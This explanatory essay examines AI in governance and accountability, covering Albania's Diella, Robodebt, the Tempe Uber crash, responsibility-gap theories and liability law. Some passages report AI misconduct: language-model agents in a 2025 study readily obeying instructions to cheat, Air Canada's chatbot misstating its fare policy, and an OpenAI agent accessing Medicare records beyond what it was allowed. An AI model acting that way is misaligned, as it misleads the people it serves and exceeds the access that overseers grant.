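An AI has no relatives to favor when it awards government contracts. It can treat the same facts the same way in every office, whereas an American defendant's sentence can depend on which judge hears the case. It can also take more evidence into account. If a consultation draws 40,000 responses, a minister will read a summary, but a language model can go through them all. These advantages aren't guaranteed, since someone can bribe the people who configure the software, and a consistent system can repeat the same mistake in every case. Even if an AI did govern better, there would still be the question of whether that gave it the right to govern.

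The argument of Jason Brennan's *Against Democracy* (2016) would seem to support rule by AI if an AI were more competent than any electorate, though Brennan doesn't propose this himself. He compares voters to a jury. If jurors convict a man without listening to the evidence, he can complain even if the court followed every procedure, because they had great power over him and used it incompetently. Brennan thinks citizens have the same complaint against ignorant voters, and he favours experiments that would give well-informed people more political power.

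In *Democratic Authority* (2008), David Estlund accepts that some people know better than others what a government should do, but denies that this entitles them to rule. A doctor may know what her neighbour should eat, but she can't order him to eat it. Estlund thinks political power needs a justification that people with different reasonable views could all accept, and they will disagree about who the experts are. They would also disagree about who should test an AI and what counts as a good result.

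This disagreement matters least when a government applies a clear law. Under the law above, a claimant who earns $600 in a fortnight loses $200 of her payment, and any other figure is a mistake. People who disagree about how generous benefits should be can still agree on which system makes fewer mistakes. So if a machine makes fewer, that is a good argument for letting it do the calculation, provided the claimant can challenge the result.

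Goals are different, because there is often no agreed standard for judging them. An AI might forecast what another billion dollars would achieve in pensions or in schools, but someone still has to decide how much a pensioner's comfort matters compared with a child's education. Even perfect knowledge of what everyone wants wouldn't settle the question. Suppose a town can afford a clinic, a school or a road, and its voters fall into three equal groups:

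| Group | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Clinic | School | Road |
| B | School | Road | Clinic |
| C | Road | Clinic | School |

If two-thirds of voters prefer a clinic to a school, two-thirds prefer the school to a road, and two-thirds prefer the road to the clinic, then whichever one the AI picks, most voters would have preferred another option. The economist Kenneth Arrow proved in 1951 that no way of combining people's rankings of three or more options can satisfy all of a short list of reasonable-sounding conditions. Someone therefore has to make the political decision of which condition to give up.

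Making law falls between the two. In 2023, the city council of Porto Alegre in Brazil unanimously passed a law that stopped the city from charging residents to replace stolen water meters. Ramiro Rosário, the councillor who had proposed it, then revealed that ChatGPT had written the text. His colleagues hadn't known, but the law was short enough for them to read and judge, so it hardly matters who drafted it. But if an AI drafts a 900-page budget law and the legislators read only a summary, they may not notice that a definition of "income" on page 614 takes money from people with irregular work. The AI would then have made part of the law, although the legislators passed it.

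### Questioning and removing those who rule

John Danaher (2016), in *The Threat of Algocracy*, applies Estlund's argument to computers. An "algocracy" is a system in which algorithms structure and constrain how people are governed. On his account, a public decision is legitimate only if the people it affects can take part in making it and understand the reasons for it. Algorithms may be so complex that even the officials who use them can't understand how they produce their results, and this could make government less legitimate even as its decisions improve.

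Danaher considers two responses. People could resist by refusing to use such systems, but they would lose the better decisions the systems make. They could instead accommodate the systems, for instance by adding human reviewers or using technology to improve their own understanding. He doubts that either would work well enough, and the experiments on human review support his doubts about reviewers.

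Few citizens understand tax law either, but an opposition party can hire an accountant who does to find out who gains from a change. There may be no expert who can analyze a large AI model's decisions in the same way. The model can write a fluent explanation of its decision, but the explanation helps only if it gives the real reasons. Danaher's argument therefore seems strongest against opaque systems and much weaker against software that follows a published formula.

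The power to remove a government may also improve its decisions. The economist Amartya Sen observed that no substantial famine had ever occurred in an independent democracy with a relatively free press. One explanation is that politicians who fear voters and newspapers have a reason to act before people starve. An AI that passed every test before taking office would not have that fear. Its designers might give it good aims instead, but citizens would have to trust that the designers had succeeded.

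### Could voters authorise an AI?

Voters already accept some decisions made by people they didn't elect. Since 1997 the Bank of England has set British interest rates, while the government sets the inflation target. The Bank's governor has to write an open letter if inflation misses the target by more than one percentage point, and Parliament can take the power back with an ordinary law. A city council could make a similar arrangement with an AI. It might let the system vary a road toll between $1 and $8 to keep traffic moving at a chosen speed, and put an official in charge who has to explain the results.

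This kind of authorisation is legitimate for the same reasons as the Bank's. Elected people choose the goal and the limits, someone answers questions, and the voters' representatives can end the arrangement. Letting an AI choose the goals is much harder to justify, even if voters approve it in a referendum. John Stuart Mill argued that freedom doesn't include the freedom to sell oneself into slavery, because doing so gives up all later freedom. An electorate that permanently handed its power to an AI would be doing something similar, and it would also bind people too young to vote.

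A temporary grant of power avoids this objection if people can end it in practice. An expiry date is safer than a right to revoke, because a legislature too divided to vote the AI out would still end its authority by failing to renew it after, say, four years. The government also has to keep enough trained staff to take over, and someone other than the AI has to run the elections and report on the AI's performance. If voters approve a model in 2027 and its developer replaces it in 2028, it isn't clear that the voters authorised the new one, so a major update should probably need fresh approval.

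A few candidates have tested the idea. In Britain's 2024 general election, the businessman Steve Endacott stood in Brighton as "AI Steve" and promised to let an AI system that gathered local people's views guide his votes in Parliament. He got 179 votes. The same year, Victor Miller ran for mayor of Cheyenne, Wyoming, promising that a chatbot called VIC would make the decisions. He got 327 votes. Either man would have legally held the office himself, so the AI would have had effective authority only while he kept his promise. If he broke it, voters would have had to wait until the next election to replace him.

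Surveys suggest more interest than these results do, but the answers depend heavily on the question. IE University's *European Tech Insights* (2021) asked 2,769 people in 11 countries whether they would support having fewer members of parliament and giving the empty seats to an AI with access to their data. About 51% of the European respondents said yes, with support reaching 66% in Spain, while 69% of British respondents were against. The question does concern handing over authority, but few respondents had used a capable chatbot in 2021, and some may have been expressing their opinion of politicians.

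In June 2025, the Pew Research Center asked 5,023 American adults whether AI should play a big role, a small role or no role in various tasks. About 70% would give it at least a small role in searching for fraud in benefit claims. Most wanted it to have no role in deciding how to govern the country. Americans seem to distinguish between setting goals and applying the law, a distinction much like the one made above. But the word "role" covers both advice and authority, so the survey can't show how many of those who accepted AI in fraud searches would let it stop someone's payments.

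*Artificial Intelligence for Political Decision-Making in the European Union* (Starke and Lünich, 2020) compared public views of an AI that advises politicians and an AI that decides alone. The 572 participants read about an EU budget decision made by politicians alone, by an AI alone, or by politicians with an AI's help. They rated politicians alone as best at giving citizens a say. They rated politicians with AI advice about as highly as politicians alone on the fairness of the process and the quality of the result. The AI alone came last on all three measures. The decision was hypothetical, and opinions may have changed since 2020, but comparing these arrangements is better than asking a single question about AI in government.

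### Albania's AI minister

In September 2025, Albania's prime minister, Edi Rama, gave an AI system called Diella the rank of minister and a task in public procurement, the state's buying of goods and services. Diella had started that January as a chatbot on the government's public services website. The National Agency for the Information Society developed it with technology from Microsoft and OpenAI. Albania hopes to join the EU by 2030, and the EU has repeatedly criticised corruption in Albania's public contracts.

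Rama was inconsistent about Diella's authority. According to IntelliNews' *Albania names world’s first AI-generated minister as Rama unveils fourth-term cabinet*, he spoke of gradually transferring procurement decisions to it. But El País' *Albania, el laboratorio de Europa en el que la IA combate* (2026) quotes him denying that he was delegating final decisions and saying that Diella would process data and give quick answers. He also argued that fair dealing was difficult in a country of cousins, where everybody knows somebody.

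On 18 September, Rama used part of his speaking time in parliament to play a video of Diella's avatar, a woman in traditional Albanian dress. In DW's translation, the synthetic voice said, "I may not be human, but I am constitutional." Opposition members banged on their desks and shouted, and the session ended after 25 minutes.

The opposition asked whom the police would arrest if Diella made a mistake or helped someone commit fraud, and whether it would be the programmer. Tirana Times (2025) reported that the president's decree made Prime Minister Rama directly responsible for Diella, so voters could at least blame him. But a prime minister is too remote to explain why a particular company lost a road contract, and according to ABC Color (2026), nobody ever named a particular person as legally responsible for Diella's decisions.

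A year after Diella's appointment, there were still no such decisions to explain. A September 2026 investigation by the Balkan Investigative Reporting Network, described in ABC Color, found that Diella's role in public tenders remained unclear. Reida Kashta, who heads Albania's procurement agency, told the network that the project was still in development and that her colleagues had only just finished writing the technical specifications. Besmir Semanaj, an IT expert, told DW that there was no public evidence that Diella had become an autonomous decision-maker. Albania's experience therefore provides almost no evidence yet on whether an AI can reduce corruption.

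By then, prosecutors were investigating AKSHI. They accuse its senior officials of rigging tenders for a criminal group in return for bribes, and in December 2025 the director and her deputy were under house arrest. IntelliNews' *Agency behind Albania's AI minister faces corruption investigation* (2026) reported in August that prosecutors had charged both women and two technology company owners, but none of the accused had been indicted. The investigation was continuing in November, when the former director reported to the prosecutors, according to Albeu's *Former AKSHI director Mirlinda Karçanaj appears before SPAK*.

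Diella's development was not among the suspect tenders, and ABC Color found no sign that anyone had used the platform for wrongdoing. The allegations concern people at the agency, and no court has tested them yet. But they reveal a gap in Rama's argument, because the people who choose the software's data and settings have relatives they could favor, even if the software has none.

Thirty-nine opposition members of parliament asked Albania's Constitutional Court to strike down the parts of two presidential decrees dealing with Diella, the country's AI minister. According to Kosmo's *Albaniens KI-Ministerin vor Gericht*, they argued that only real people may hold government office and that an algorithm can't be accountable to citizens. The court rejected their request on 8 October 2026 and published its reasons a month later. It held that it couldn't review the decrees in this kind of case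 because they concerned the prime minister individually and set no general rules. ATV's *Пропао покушај разрјешења албанске АИ министарке* stresses that the ruling therefore didn't confirm that the appointment was constitutional. *Kushtetuesja rrëzon kërkesën për shfuqizimin e dekreteve për ministren virtuale* (2026) reports that two judges dissented and would have struck the provisions down.

The court rejected the opposition's challenge but accepted much of its argument. It described Diella as a data-processing tool with no legal personality, not as a member of the cabinet. According to Radio Nacional's *Rrëzimi i kërkesës për shfuqizimin e "Diellës", Kushtetuesja zbardh vendimin* (2026), the court added that technology can't take over or transfer powers that the law gives to officials, and that responsibility always stays with the official or body holding the power. It also said that public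 bodies must supervise any AI they use and be able to suspend it if someone might have manipulated its data. One judge agreed with the result but thought his colleagues had gone beyond what the case required.

*Ministrja Diella prezanton modelin e ri të Prokurimeve të Përqendruara* (Kalemi, 2026) reports that the government presented a new procurement model on 17 November 2026. In the government's account of the event, *Modeli i ri i Prokurimit të Përqendruar* (Media and Information Agency, 2026), Rama says that technology will support every stage but that humans will still make the decisions. He also says that work on the new electronic system is only now ready to begin. The system will draw on more than 40 public registers so that companies no longer have to collect documents for each bid, a benefit that would not depend on Diella judging bids.

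Rama also announced a second AI system, Gjoni, to work alongside Diella. According to Albeu, he told reporters that, "contrary to what was said at the beginning", anyone with concerns would be able to check the process by hand. This is an improvement, because a losing bidder can't challenge a score without seeing how the state arrived at it.

A human decision at the end may still leave the software with a lot of effective authority. Rama expects Diella to oversee the technical specifications, the maximum price and the evaluation of bids. Suppose two companies bid to repair a school:

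| | Price | Price score | Quality score | Total if price counts for 60% | Total if price counts for 70% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Company A | €900,000 | 100 | 70 | 88 | 91 |
| Company B | €1,000,000 | 90 | 90 | 90 | 90 |

Company B wins the contract if price counts for 60% of the total score, but Company A wins if it counts for 70%. An official who wanted to help his cousin at Company A could set the weight at 70% once he knew roughly what each company would offer, then have a machine that can't be bribed calculate the scores. A different official, signing the contract, would see only that Company A had the higher score. To prevent this, the state has to fix and publish the weights before anyone bids, and an auditor has to look for patterns in who sets them.

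Rama's own figures suggest that ordinary reforms can achieve a good deal. He said that direct negotiations without prior notice fell from 31% of procurement procedures in 2012 to 2.4% in 2025, a drop Diella can't have caused. The figures come from a politician defending his record, and a public tender can still be rigged, but they are a reason to compare any future results with what better rules and more open data could have done without AI.

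### Robodebt

Between 2015 and 2019, Australia's government used a partly automated system, later known as Robodebt, to claim back welfare payments. The system used fixed-rule software rather than AI in the modern sense. The tax office had figures for people's annual income, but benefits depended on what they earned each fortnight. When someone didn't supply the fortnightly figures, the system divided their annual income by 26 and used the result as their income for every fortnight.

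Suppose a woman earns $2,000 a fortnight for half the year. She then loses her job, earns nothing for 13 fortnights and receives $500 in benefits for each. Under the imaginary law described earlier, she owes nothing. But her income for the year is $26,000, which averages $1,000 a fortnight. The software would calculate that each payment should have been $400 lower and bill her for $5,200 in repayments.

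The government claimed at least A$1.76 billion in unlawful debts from about 433,000 people, according to the Federal Court judge who approved a settlement in 2021, and it collected about A$751 million. In July 2023, the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme called the scheme "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal". Two mothers told the commission about sons who had killed themselves while the government was pursuing them for debts. The government had expected the scheme to save about A$4.7 billion, but the commission calculated that it had lost about A$565 million.

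Human approval would have prevented most of Robodebt's false debts if officers had first needed to obtain the person's fortnightly pay figures. Before the scheme, officers who saw a mismatch between tax and benefit records often asked employers for these figures. Robodebt left the person accused to find payslips that could be several years old. Having officers check every debt would have been slow and expensive, and the government had adopted the scheme largely to avoid that work.

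An officer who only had to approve the result would have prevented very little. In the scheme's first stage, in 2015, officers did much of the process by hand and still used averages when people didn't reply. The software's arithmetic was correct, so a reviewer who checked it would have found nothing wrong. The fault was in the rule, which people had chosen. Lawyers in the social services department had advised in 2014 that this use of averages didn't fit the law, but the proposal that went to cabinet didn't mention that the law needed to change.

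Colleen Taylor, a compliance officer, warned her superiors that the scheme was treating people unfairly, but she had no power to stop it. From 2017 onwards, members of an administrative tribunal cancelled debts based on averages. They had final authority over each case they heard, unless the government appealed. An appeal would have led to a published ruling from a higher level of the tribunal, but the government didn't appeal and kept sending the same demands to other people. It stopped using averaging as the sole basis for debts only in November 2019, when it conceded in a Federal Court case that a debt calculated this way was unlawful.

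The commission made 57 recommendations. For automated decisions, it called for a consistent legal framework with a clear way to seek review, plain-language explanations, and published business rules and algorithms that independent experts could examine. It also proposed a body with the power to monitor and audit these systems. In 2016, an independent auditor could have compared a few hundred averaged debts with real payslips and shown that the method didn't work, long before most of the victims received a letter.

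## Who answers when an AI's decision goes wrong?

The Robodebt software applied a rule that officials had chosen, so the royal commission could ask who had chosen it and why. An AI system that learns from data may follow rules that nobody wrote or even knows about. If it harms someone, it may be hard to find a person who deserves the blame.

### The responsibility gap

Matthias (2004) named this problem in *The responsibility gap*. He begins with the ordinary view that people are responsible only for what they can control. A manufacturer controls how a machine works and passes that control to the owner through an operating manual that describes what the machine will do. A woman who burns her house down with a candle is responsible because everyone knows how candles behave, but if the candle explodes, the manufacturer is responsible.

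Matthias argues that this division stops working for machines that keep learning while people use them. He imagines a Mars rover that photographs the ground, records how hard it was to cross, and uses those records to choose later routes. The rover then drives into a hole, though the operator didn't steer it there. The programmer can reply that her method was sound and that the rover acted on experience it had gained on Mars.

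Some machines also have to make mistakes to learn. A lift system in an office tower might learn by trial and error where to leave its empty lifts. The manufacturer may be able to prove that average waiting times will fall, but it can't predict that an executive on the 34th floor will wait half an hour and miss an expensive meeting. Matthias concludes that nobody has enough control over such a machine to deserve blame for what it does, and that society can't realistically give these machines up.

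Matthias's argument is more convincing about single mistakes than about the risk of mistakes. A brewery can't foresee which of its bottles will burst, but if it knows that one in a thousand will, it is responsible for selling them. Matthias rejects statistical answers like this because a good average across all lifts doesn't guarantee that a particular lift won't make an error. But a manufacturer doesn't need a guarantee to decide whether a risk is acceptable, and it can answer for that decision. Matthias himself allows that it may be responsible for selling the lifts without a proper warning.

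He also dismisses having an expert check every result. One of his examples is software that looks for lung cancer in places without an experienced pathologist. He says that if an expert were available to check every machine, nobody would need the machine. But many hospitals now use AI to save time for doctors they already employ, so an expert is often available, although she may miss the machine's mistakes.

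Sparrow (2007), in *Killer Robots*, applies similar reasoning to war. He imagines an autonomous aircraft that bombs soldiers who have laid down their weapons, perhaps because it calculated that guarding them would be too great a burden. A human pilot who did this would face trial for a war crime. The aircraft's programmers may have warned the army that it could attack the wrong people, and they can't predict what it will do once it has learned from experience. The commander took a risk by sending it, much as she does when she orders artillery fire that may land off target. But a shell doesn't choose its target, and Sparrow argues that the more the aircraft chooses for itself, the less fair it is to punish her for the choice. Punishing the aircraft would be pointless, because it can't suffer.

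Sparrow compares autonomous weapons to child soldiers, who make choices their commanders don't fully control but are too young to be fully responsible for them. He thinks armies owe their enemies and grieving relatives someone who can answer for each death, and that using a weapon is wrong if nobody can.

He thinks requiring a person to approve each attack would solve the problem only for a while, because armies will want to act faster than people can. Even during that time, human approval might not solve it. If a pilot relies on an AI display to tell friends from enemies and the display is wrong, the AI has in effect decided whom to attack.

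Sparrow's conclusion applies only to a weapon so independent that sending it into battle no longer makes the commander responsible for what it does. Most real weapons will be less independent. If an officer knows that her drone mistakes surrendering soldiers for fighters one time in 50, and she sends it where soldiers are surrendering, she has done something wrong herself. A gap in responsibility remains only if everyone took reasonable precautions and the weapon did something nobody had reason to expect.

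### Accepting responsibility in advance

Champagne and Tonkens (2013), in *Bridging the Responsibility Gap in Automated Warfare*, propose a way to fill even this gap. Before an army used an autonomous weapon, a senior commander or a president would accept "blank check" responsibility, publicly taking on blame and punishment for whatever the weapon did. The person would have to agree freely, knowing that the weapon might act unpredictably, and agreeing would be a condition of holding the post. They compare this person to a ship's captain, who accepts blame for her officers' actions even when she had no part in them.

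The proposal would give commanders a good reason to be careful, because someone who could go to prison for a drone's mistakes will want to see the test results. If nobody is willing to take responsibility for the weapon, the army should not use it. Champagne and Tonkens, who don't endorse such weapons, accept that result.

It is less clear that signing can make someone guilty. If the commander was careless, she deserves blame whether or not she signed. If she did everything right, signing doesn't make her guilty, just as a man who confesses in advance to a burglary isn't guilty when someone else commits it. The law sometimes punishes people who weren't at fault, but mostly for minor offences, and killing prisoners is one of the worst crimes.

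She can accept in advance a duty to answer. Without pretending to be guilty, she can promise to find out what happened, explain it to the families, apologise and prevent it from happening again. She needs a real connection to the weapon, since an apology from a stranger would mean little. An organisation can make this duty part of a job, which Albania apparently failed to do for its AI minister, Diella.

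Some writers deny that there is a responsibility gap. *Responsibility in Machine-Age Warfare* (2026) argues that any lack of accountability for military AI comes from deliberate or negligent choices by institutions, not from the technology. Kiener, in *AI and Responsibility*, thinks the difficulty is an abundance of responsibility rather than a gap. This seems right about most systems in use today, because someone trained the system, someone bought it, and someone decided how much checking it needed. But when so many people share responsibility, whoever was nearest when things went wrong may get the blame.

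### The crash in Tempe

On 18 March 2018, an Uber self-driving test car killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed her bicycle across a dark road in Tempe, Arizona. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates serious American transport accidents, published its findings in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

The car's sensors detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact. At about 43 miles an hour, that left more than 100 metres in which to stop. But she was outside a crosswalk, and Fortune (2019) reports that Uber had not programmed the software to recognise and react to jaywalkers. The software classified her as a vehicle, then an unknown object, then a bicycle, and kept changing the classification. With each change, it did not use her earlier positions, so it did not calculate that she was walking into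 the car's path.

With 1.2 seconds left, the software determined that a collision was imminent. It then did nothing for a second, because Uber had built in a delay to keep the car from braking hard at false alarms. By the time the delay ended, even full braking could not have prevented the crash. The car sounded an alert and began to slow gently. According to Insurance Journal (2019), Uber hadn't designed it to brake hard when braking could only make a collision less severe. METRO Magazine reports that the Volvo's factory-installed emergency braking was switched off whenever Uber's system was driving.

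Uber relied on the operator, Rafaela Vasquez, to handle emergencies. She sat alone behind the wheel and looked down for much of the trip. Soon after the crash, she told investigators that she had been watching the self-driving system's display and had not been using either of her phones, but the NTSB concluded that her personal phone had distracted her. She looked up about one second before the impact and began to steer 0.02 seconds before it, when the car was travelling at 39 miles an hour.

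The NTSB named the operator's failure to watch the road and the driving system as the probable cause. It also criticised Uber for assessing risks poorly, supervising its operators badly and doing too little to prevent them from becoming complacent after hours of the car driving well. A few months before the crash, Uber had reduced the number of operators in each car from two to one.

In March 2019 an Arizona prosecutor found no basis for criminal charges against Uber. Prosecutors charged Vasquez with negligent homicide in 2020, and in July 2023 she pleaded guilty to the lesser crime of endangerment. The judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation. Uber settled privately with members of Herzberg's family, but none of its managers or engineers faced charges.

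In *Moral Crumple Zones*, Elish (2019) names the position Vasquez was in. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. A moral crumple zone is a person who takes the blame when an automated system fails, although she had little control over it. Her taking the blame protects the machine's reputation and the company behind it.

The description fits Vasquez only partly. She could see the road, she had a brake pedal, and the NTSB thought an attentive operator would probably have avoided the crash or made it less severe. A driver who killed someone while looking at her phone in an ordinary car would deserve punishment too. But it seems unfair that she was the only person to face charges, because Uber had far more control over how often such crashes would happen.

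Suppose a company has 100 test cars, and each car's operator has to prevent an accident three times a year. The operators are good, but each is distracted 5% of the time. An individual operator will probably get through the year without missing an emergency, and may reasonably feel that she is doing well. But the company should expect about 15 missed emergencies out of 300. It can't know which operators will miss them, but it can put a second person in each car, shorten shifts or leave the factory brakes switched on.

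### Whom people blame, and what they ask machines to do

Vasquez's treatment may reflect a common way of judging these accidents. In *Drivers are blamed more than their automated cars when both make mistakes*, Awad, Levine and colleagues (2020) asked people about hypothetical crashes in which a car killed a pedestrian. Each car had a primary driver and a secondary driver who could take over, and either could be a person or a machine. In some crashes only one driver made a mistake, for instance when the secondary driver took over a car on a safe course and steered it into the pedestrian. In others both made mistakes, with the primary driver heading for the pedestrian and the secondary driver failing to intervene.

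When only one driver had made a mistake, participants blamed that driver more, whether it was a person or a machine. When a person and a machine had both made mistakes, as in the Tempe crash, participants blamed the machine less. Awad and colleagues worry that juries will therefore be too lenient towards faulty automated cars, and suggest that federal safety laws would work better than leaving the standards to the courts.

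The participants read short stories rather than sitting through a trial, where lawyers would have shown them how the car worked. Few people had ridden in a self-driving car then, so opinions may have changed since. Participants may also have had a sensible reason for their answers, since a person, unlike a machine, can feel guilt. But if real juries behave similarly, a company can reduce the blame its product gets by putting a person beside it, even if that person prevents no accidents.

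Delegation can also change what people are willing to do. *Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues, 2025) reports 13 studies with more than 8,000 participants. In the main task, people saw a die roll and earned more money for reporting higher numbers. Some reported the number themselves, and others had a machine report it.

About 95% of people who reported the die roll themselves were honest. About three-quarters were honest when they had to give the machine explicit rules, such as "if the die shows two, report two". When they only had to set a goal somewhere between accuracy and profit, honesty fell to between 12% and 16%. People seem to find it easier to ask for a high profit than to write a dishonest rule. Choosing examples for the machine to learn from also led to more cheating than writing rules.

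The researchers also compared human and machine agents given instructions in ordinary language. People didn't consistently ask machines to cheat more than they asked other people to. But the machines were far more likely than the humans to obey instructions to cheat as much as possible. Explicit, task-specific prohibitions reduced this obedience but usually didn't eliminate it.

The stakes were small, and participants who lied about a die didn't have to think about anyone they were hurting. Someone who might lose her job or go to prison would probably be more careful. The language models were also older, and newer ones may refuse more often. Still, participants who set goals for an AI were using it much as companies use AI agents. The garden chain that wanted cheap pesticide disposal, for example, didn't have to order anyone to break the law.

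A human subordinate can refuse an improper order. Suppose 20 managers in a large company each ask for a fraudulent report. If human accountants agree 40% of the time, they produce eight false reports, and some of the 12 who refuse may warn someone. If an AI agrees 90% of the time, it produces 18. The company can train the AI to refuse and report such requests, but if it relies on AI agents alone, it loses the people who might have noticed a fraud that the training didn't cover.

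### Who has to pay

Lawmakers and courts can decide who should compensate the victim without first settling whether anyone is morally to blame. They can require payment from the company that uses the AI, the company that made it, or a company that has formally accepted responsibility for it.

After his grandmother died in 2022, Jake Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced fares for bereaved travellers. It told him he could apply for the reduction within 90 days of buying his ticket. The airline's real policy, on a page the chatbot linked to, didn't allow applications after the trip, and Air Canada refused him the reduction. The British Columbia small-claims tribunal that heard the case said the airline was in effect arguing that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions.

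In February 2024, the tribunal rejected the idea that a company can avoid responsibility by treating its software as a separate party. It held that Air Canada was responsible for all the information on its website, whether it came from an ordinary page or a chatbot, and that the airline hadn't taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate. Moffatt received about C$812, including interest and fees. The ruling doesn't bind other courts, and because it rests on carelessness, a company that had tested its chatbot thoroughly might have a better defence.

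The EU's revised Product Liability Directive holds manufacturers mainly responsible. It covers software, including AI, as well as physical goods. An injured person must prove that the product was defective and that the defect caused the harm, but not that the manufacturer was careless. EU countries have until 9 December 2026 to write the directive into national law, and it applies to products that companies put on the market after that date. The older rules, from 1985, still cover earlier products.

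The directive partly addresses Matthias's argument. When a court decides whether a product was defective, it must consider the effect of any ability to keep learning after the sale. The manufacturer also remains liable for defects that arise later from updates or other changes under its control. A company therefore can't escape liability simply by saying that its machine learned the dangerous behaviour after it was sold.

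Proving a defect can still be hard. If a diagnostic system misses one cancer in 20 and doctors miss one in ten, a single missed cancer doesn't show that the system is defective. The directive lets courts order companies to disclose evidence. Courts can also presume a defect if the claimant shows that one is likely and technical complexity makes it excessively difficult to prove. The directive covers death, injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), and some damage to property and data. It doesn't cover purely financial losses, so it wouldn't have helped Moffatt and wouldn't help someone wrongly refused a loan by an AI.

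Britain has chosen a third solution for self-driving cars. Under the Automated Vehicles Act 2024, the government can authorise a car to drive itself only if it can do so safely and legally without a person watching it. Each authorised car must have a company, called an authorised self-driving entity, that answers for how it drives. While the car is driving itself, the person in the driver's seat can't be prosecuted for offences such as careless driving, though she is still responsible for other things, such as insurance. She can lose her protection from prosecution if she doesn't take over in time when the car signals her to.

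Regulators can fine the company or withdraw its authorisation, and hiding safety information from them can be a crime. Under an earlier law, the car's insurer pays injured people first and can then try to recover the money from whoever was at fault. The government plans to have the whole system running in the second half of 2027.

The act wouldn't have protected Vasquez, because Uber's test car did need someone to watch it. But it divides responsibility much more clearly. The user has to watch the car if it needs watching, and a manufacturer that wants to tell customers they needn't watch has to convince the government first and then take responsibility for the driving.

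AI agents can also affect people who never chose to deal with them. In 2026 an OpenAI agent gained access to a portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. Deciding who should answer for such an event starts with evidence, and different organisations usually hold different parts of it. The agency that runs a portal can see which records were opened but may not know that an AI opened them, while the developer can see what its agent did but may not know whose records they were. The agency can't check what happened or warn patients until the developer tells it about the access, so the timing of that disclosure can matter to patients as much as the timing of the access itself.

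Answering to parliament is separate from paying for the harm. Australian ministers answer to parliament for their departments, so members can ask a minister how well the government protected a portal and when officials learned of a problem. But the minister can't explain why an American company's AI agent went to the portal. A parliamentary committee can invite the company's executives to explain, but it can't easily force them to come from abroad. A government could make this easier by requiring AI developers to report such incidents within a fixed time and to name someone in the country who must answer questions.

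### One hospital under three rules

Liability also affects how much human review an organisation pays for. Suppose a hospital buys an AI system that makes diagnoses from scans. Without review, the system makes 20 harmful mistakes a year, each costing the patient $100,000. The hospital can pay $400,000 a year for real review, in which a doctor has enough time to study each scan and cuts harmful mistakes to ten a year, including any she introduces. It can pay $50,000 a year for token review, in which she signs off every diagnosis without preventing any mistakes. It can also choose to have no review.

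Counting both the harm and the cost of review, real review costs everyone together $1.4 million a year, compared with $2 million for no review and $2.05 million for token review. The hospital, however, considers only its own costs, and they depend on who has to pay for the harm:

| Who pays for the harm | Hospital's cost with real review | With token review | With no review |
|---|---|---|---|
| The reviewer | $400,000 | $50,000 | $2 million |
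| The hospital | $1.4 million | $2.05 million | $2 million |
| The maker | $400,000 | $50,000 | $0 |

If **the reviewer pays**, the hospital does best with token review. Without a reviewer, it would have to pay for the harm itself. The doctor would much rather review the scans properly, because that would halve the claims against her, but the hospital decides how many scans she gets. She can't pay $2 million a year, so most injured patients will get little. If she can, she may protect herself by rejecting every doubtful diagnosis, which could lead to unnecessary biopsies.

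This rule is rare in its pure form, because employers usually have to pay for their employees' carelessness. But reviewers can lose more than money. If the hospital's insurance covers the claims but the doctor could lose her licence, the hospital still has a reason to value her signature more than her judgement.

If the hospital has to pay when a decision goes wrong, it chooses real review, and token review becomes the worst option. Having a doctor take the blame doesn't help the hospital, because it pays anyway. It also has a reason to measure whether she catches mistakes.

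This rule can also justify having no reviewer. Real review prevents half of the harmful mistakes, so it pays for itself only if the system would otherwise make more than eight a year. If a new version makes six, the hospital pays $600,000 without review and $700,000 with it, so it will let the AI decide alone. No one has to set a date for this in advance or argue about whether the AI is good enough, because the hospital has the information and the incentive to decide.

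If the maker pays, the hospital has no financial reason to review anything. But the maker would save $1 million a year if the hospital reviewed the scans properly, so it could offer the hospital $500,000 to do so, and both would gain. The maker would have to check that the hospital was actually doing the reviews properly.

The maker also has the best chance of improving the system. Suppose it has sold the system to 50 hospitals and could spend $5 million to halve the mistakes, which would prevent $1 million of harm a year at each hospital. If the maker has to pay for the harm, the improvement saves it $50 million a year. A single hospital would save only $1 million a year, and it probably couldn't change the software anyway. Hospitals that had to pay for the harm themselves might offer more for a safer system, but only if they could tell which system was safer.

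If a manufacturer can avoid liability by blaming the human reviewer, it has a reason to favor token review. It might warn that a doctor must confirm every diagnosis while advertising how many scans a doctor can review in an hour. The EU directive limits this strategy. If a defect and someone else's mistake both contributed to an injury, the manufacturer still owes the patient full compensation, although it may be able to recover some of the money from the hospital.

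In all three cases, the calculation assumes that injured patients file claims. Many people never learn that an AI read their scan, let alone that it made a mistake. If only one in five files a claim, a hospital that has to pay for the harm expects to pay $400,000 without review and $600,000 with real review, including the doctor's time. It will drop the review even though this would have prevented $1 million of harm. Clear liability therefore works much better if someone audits a sample of past scans and the hospital has to tell patients about any mistakes found.

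### When money is not enough

A company that will certainly pay for its AI's mistakes can reasonably decide for itself how many people should check them, as long as the payment fully compensates the victims. Moffatt wanted the price of an air fare, and he got it when he received C$812. He would probably not have been better off if an employee had approved every chatbot answer and travellers had waited two days for a reply. The same applies to late deliveries, wrong bills and many refused refunds, if customers can discover the mistake and the company has the money to pay.

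The argument is weaker when the payment only puts a price on the harm. In the hospital with the improved AI, review would cut harmful mistakes from six a year to three, but the hospital drops it to save $100,000. If the mistakes cause a few extra weeks of back pain, patients might accept that choice in return for cheaper care. If the mistakes kill patients, the compensation can only go to their relatives.

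Lawmakers could set the compensation for a death much higher. At $1 million for each mistake, the hospital would keep the reviewer, because she would prevent $3 million of harm for $400,000. But if the AI improved enough, paying compensation would again be cheaper than keeping her. This is a reason for a named person to decide openly whether to keep the reviewer, and to defend that decision, instead of leaving it to whoever negotiates the insurance. It isn't a reason to keep a reviewer forever, because every hospital has to stop spending on safety somewhere, with or without AI.

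Having to pay compensation also deters governments less. When Australia compensated the victims of Robodebt, the money came from taxpayers, including some of the victims, and the ministers responsible for the scheme didn't have to pay any of it themselves. An agency that can pass on the cost like this needs another reason to be careful, such as the risk that officials will lose their jobs and ministers will lose an election.

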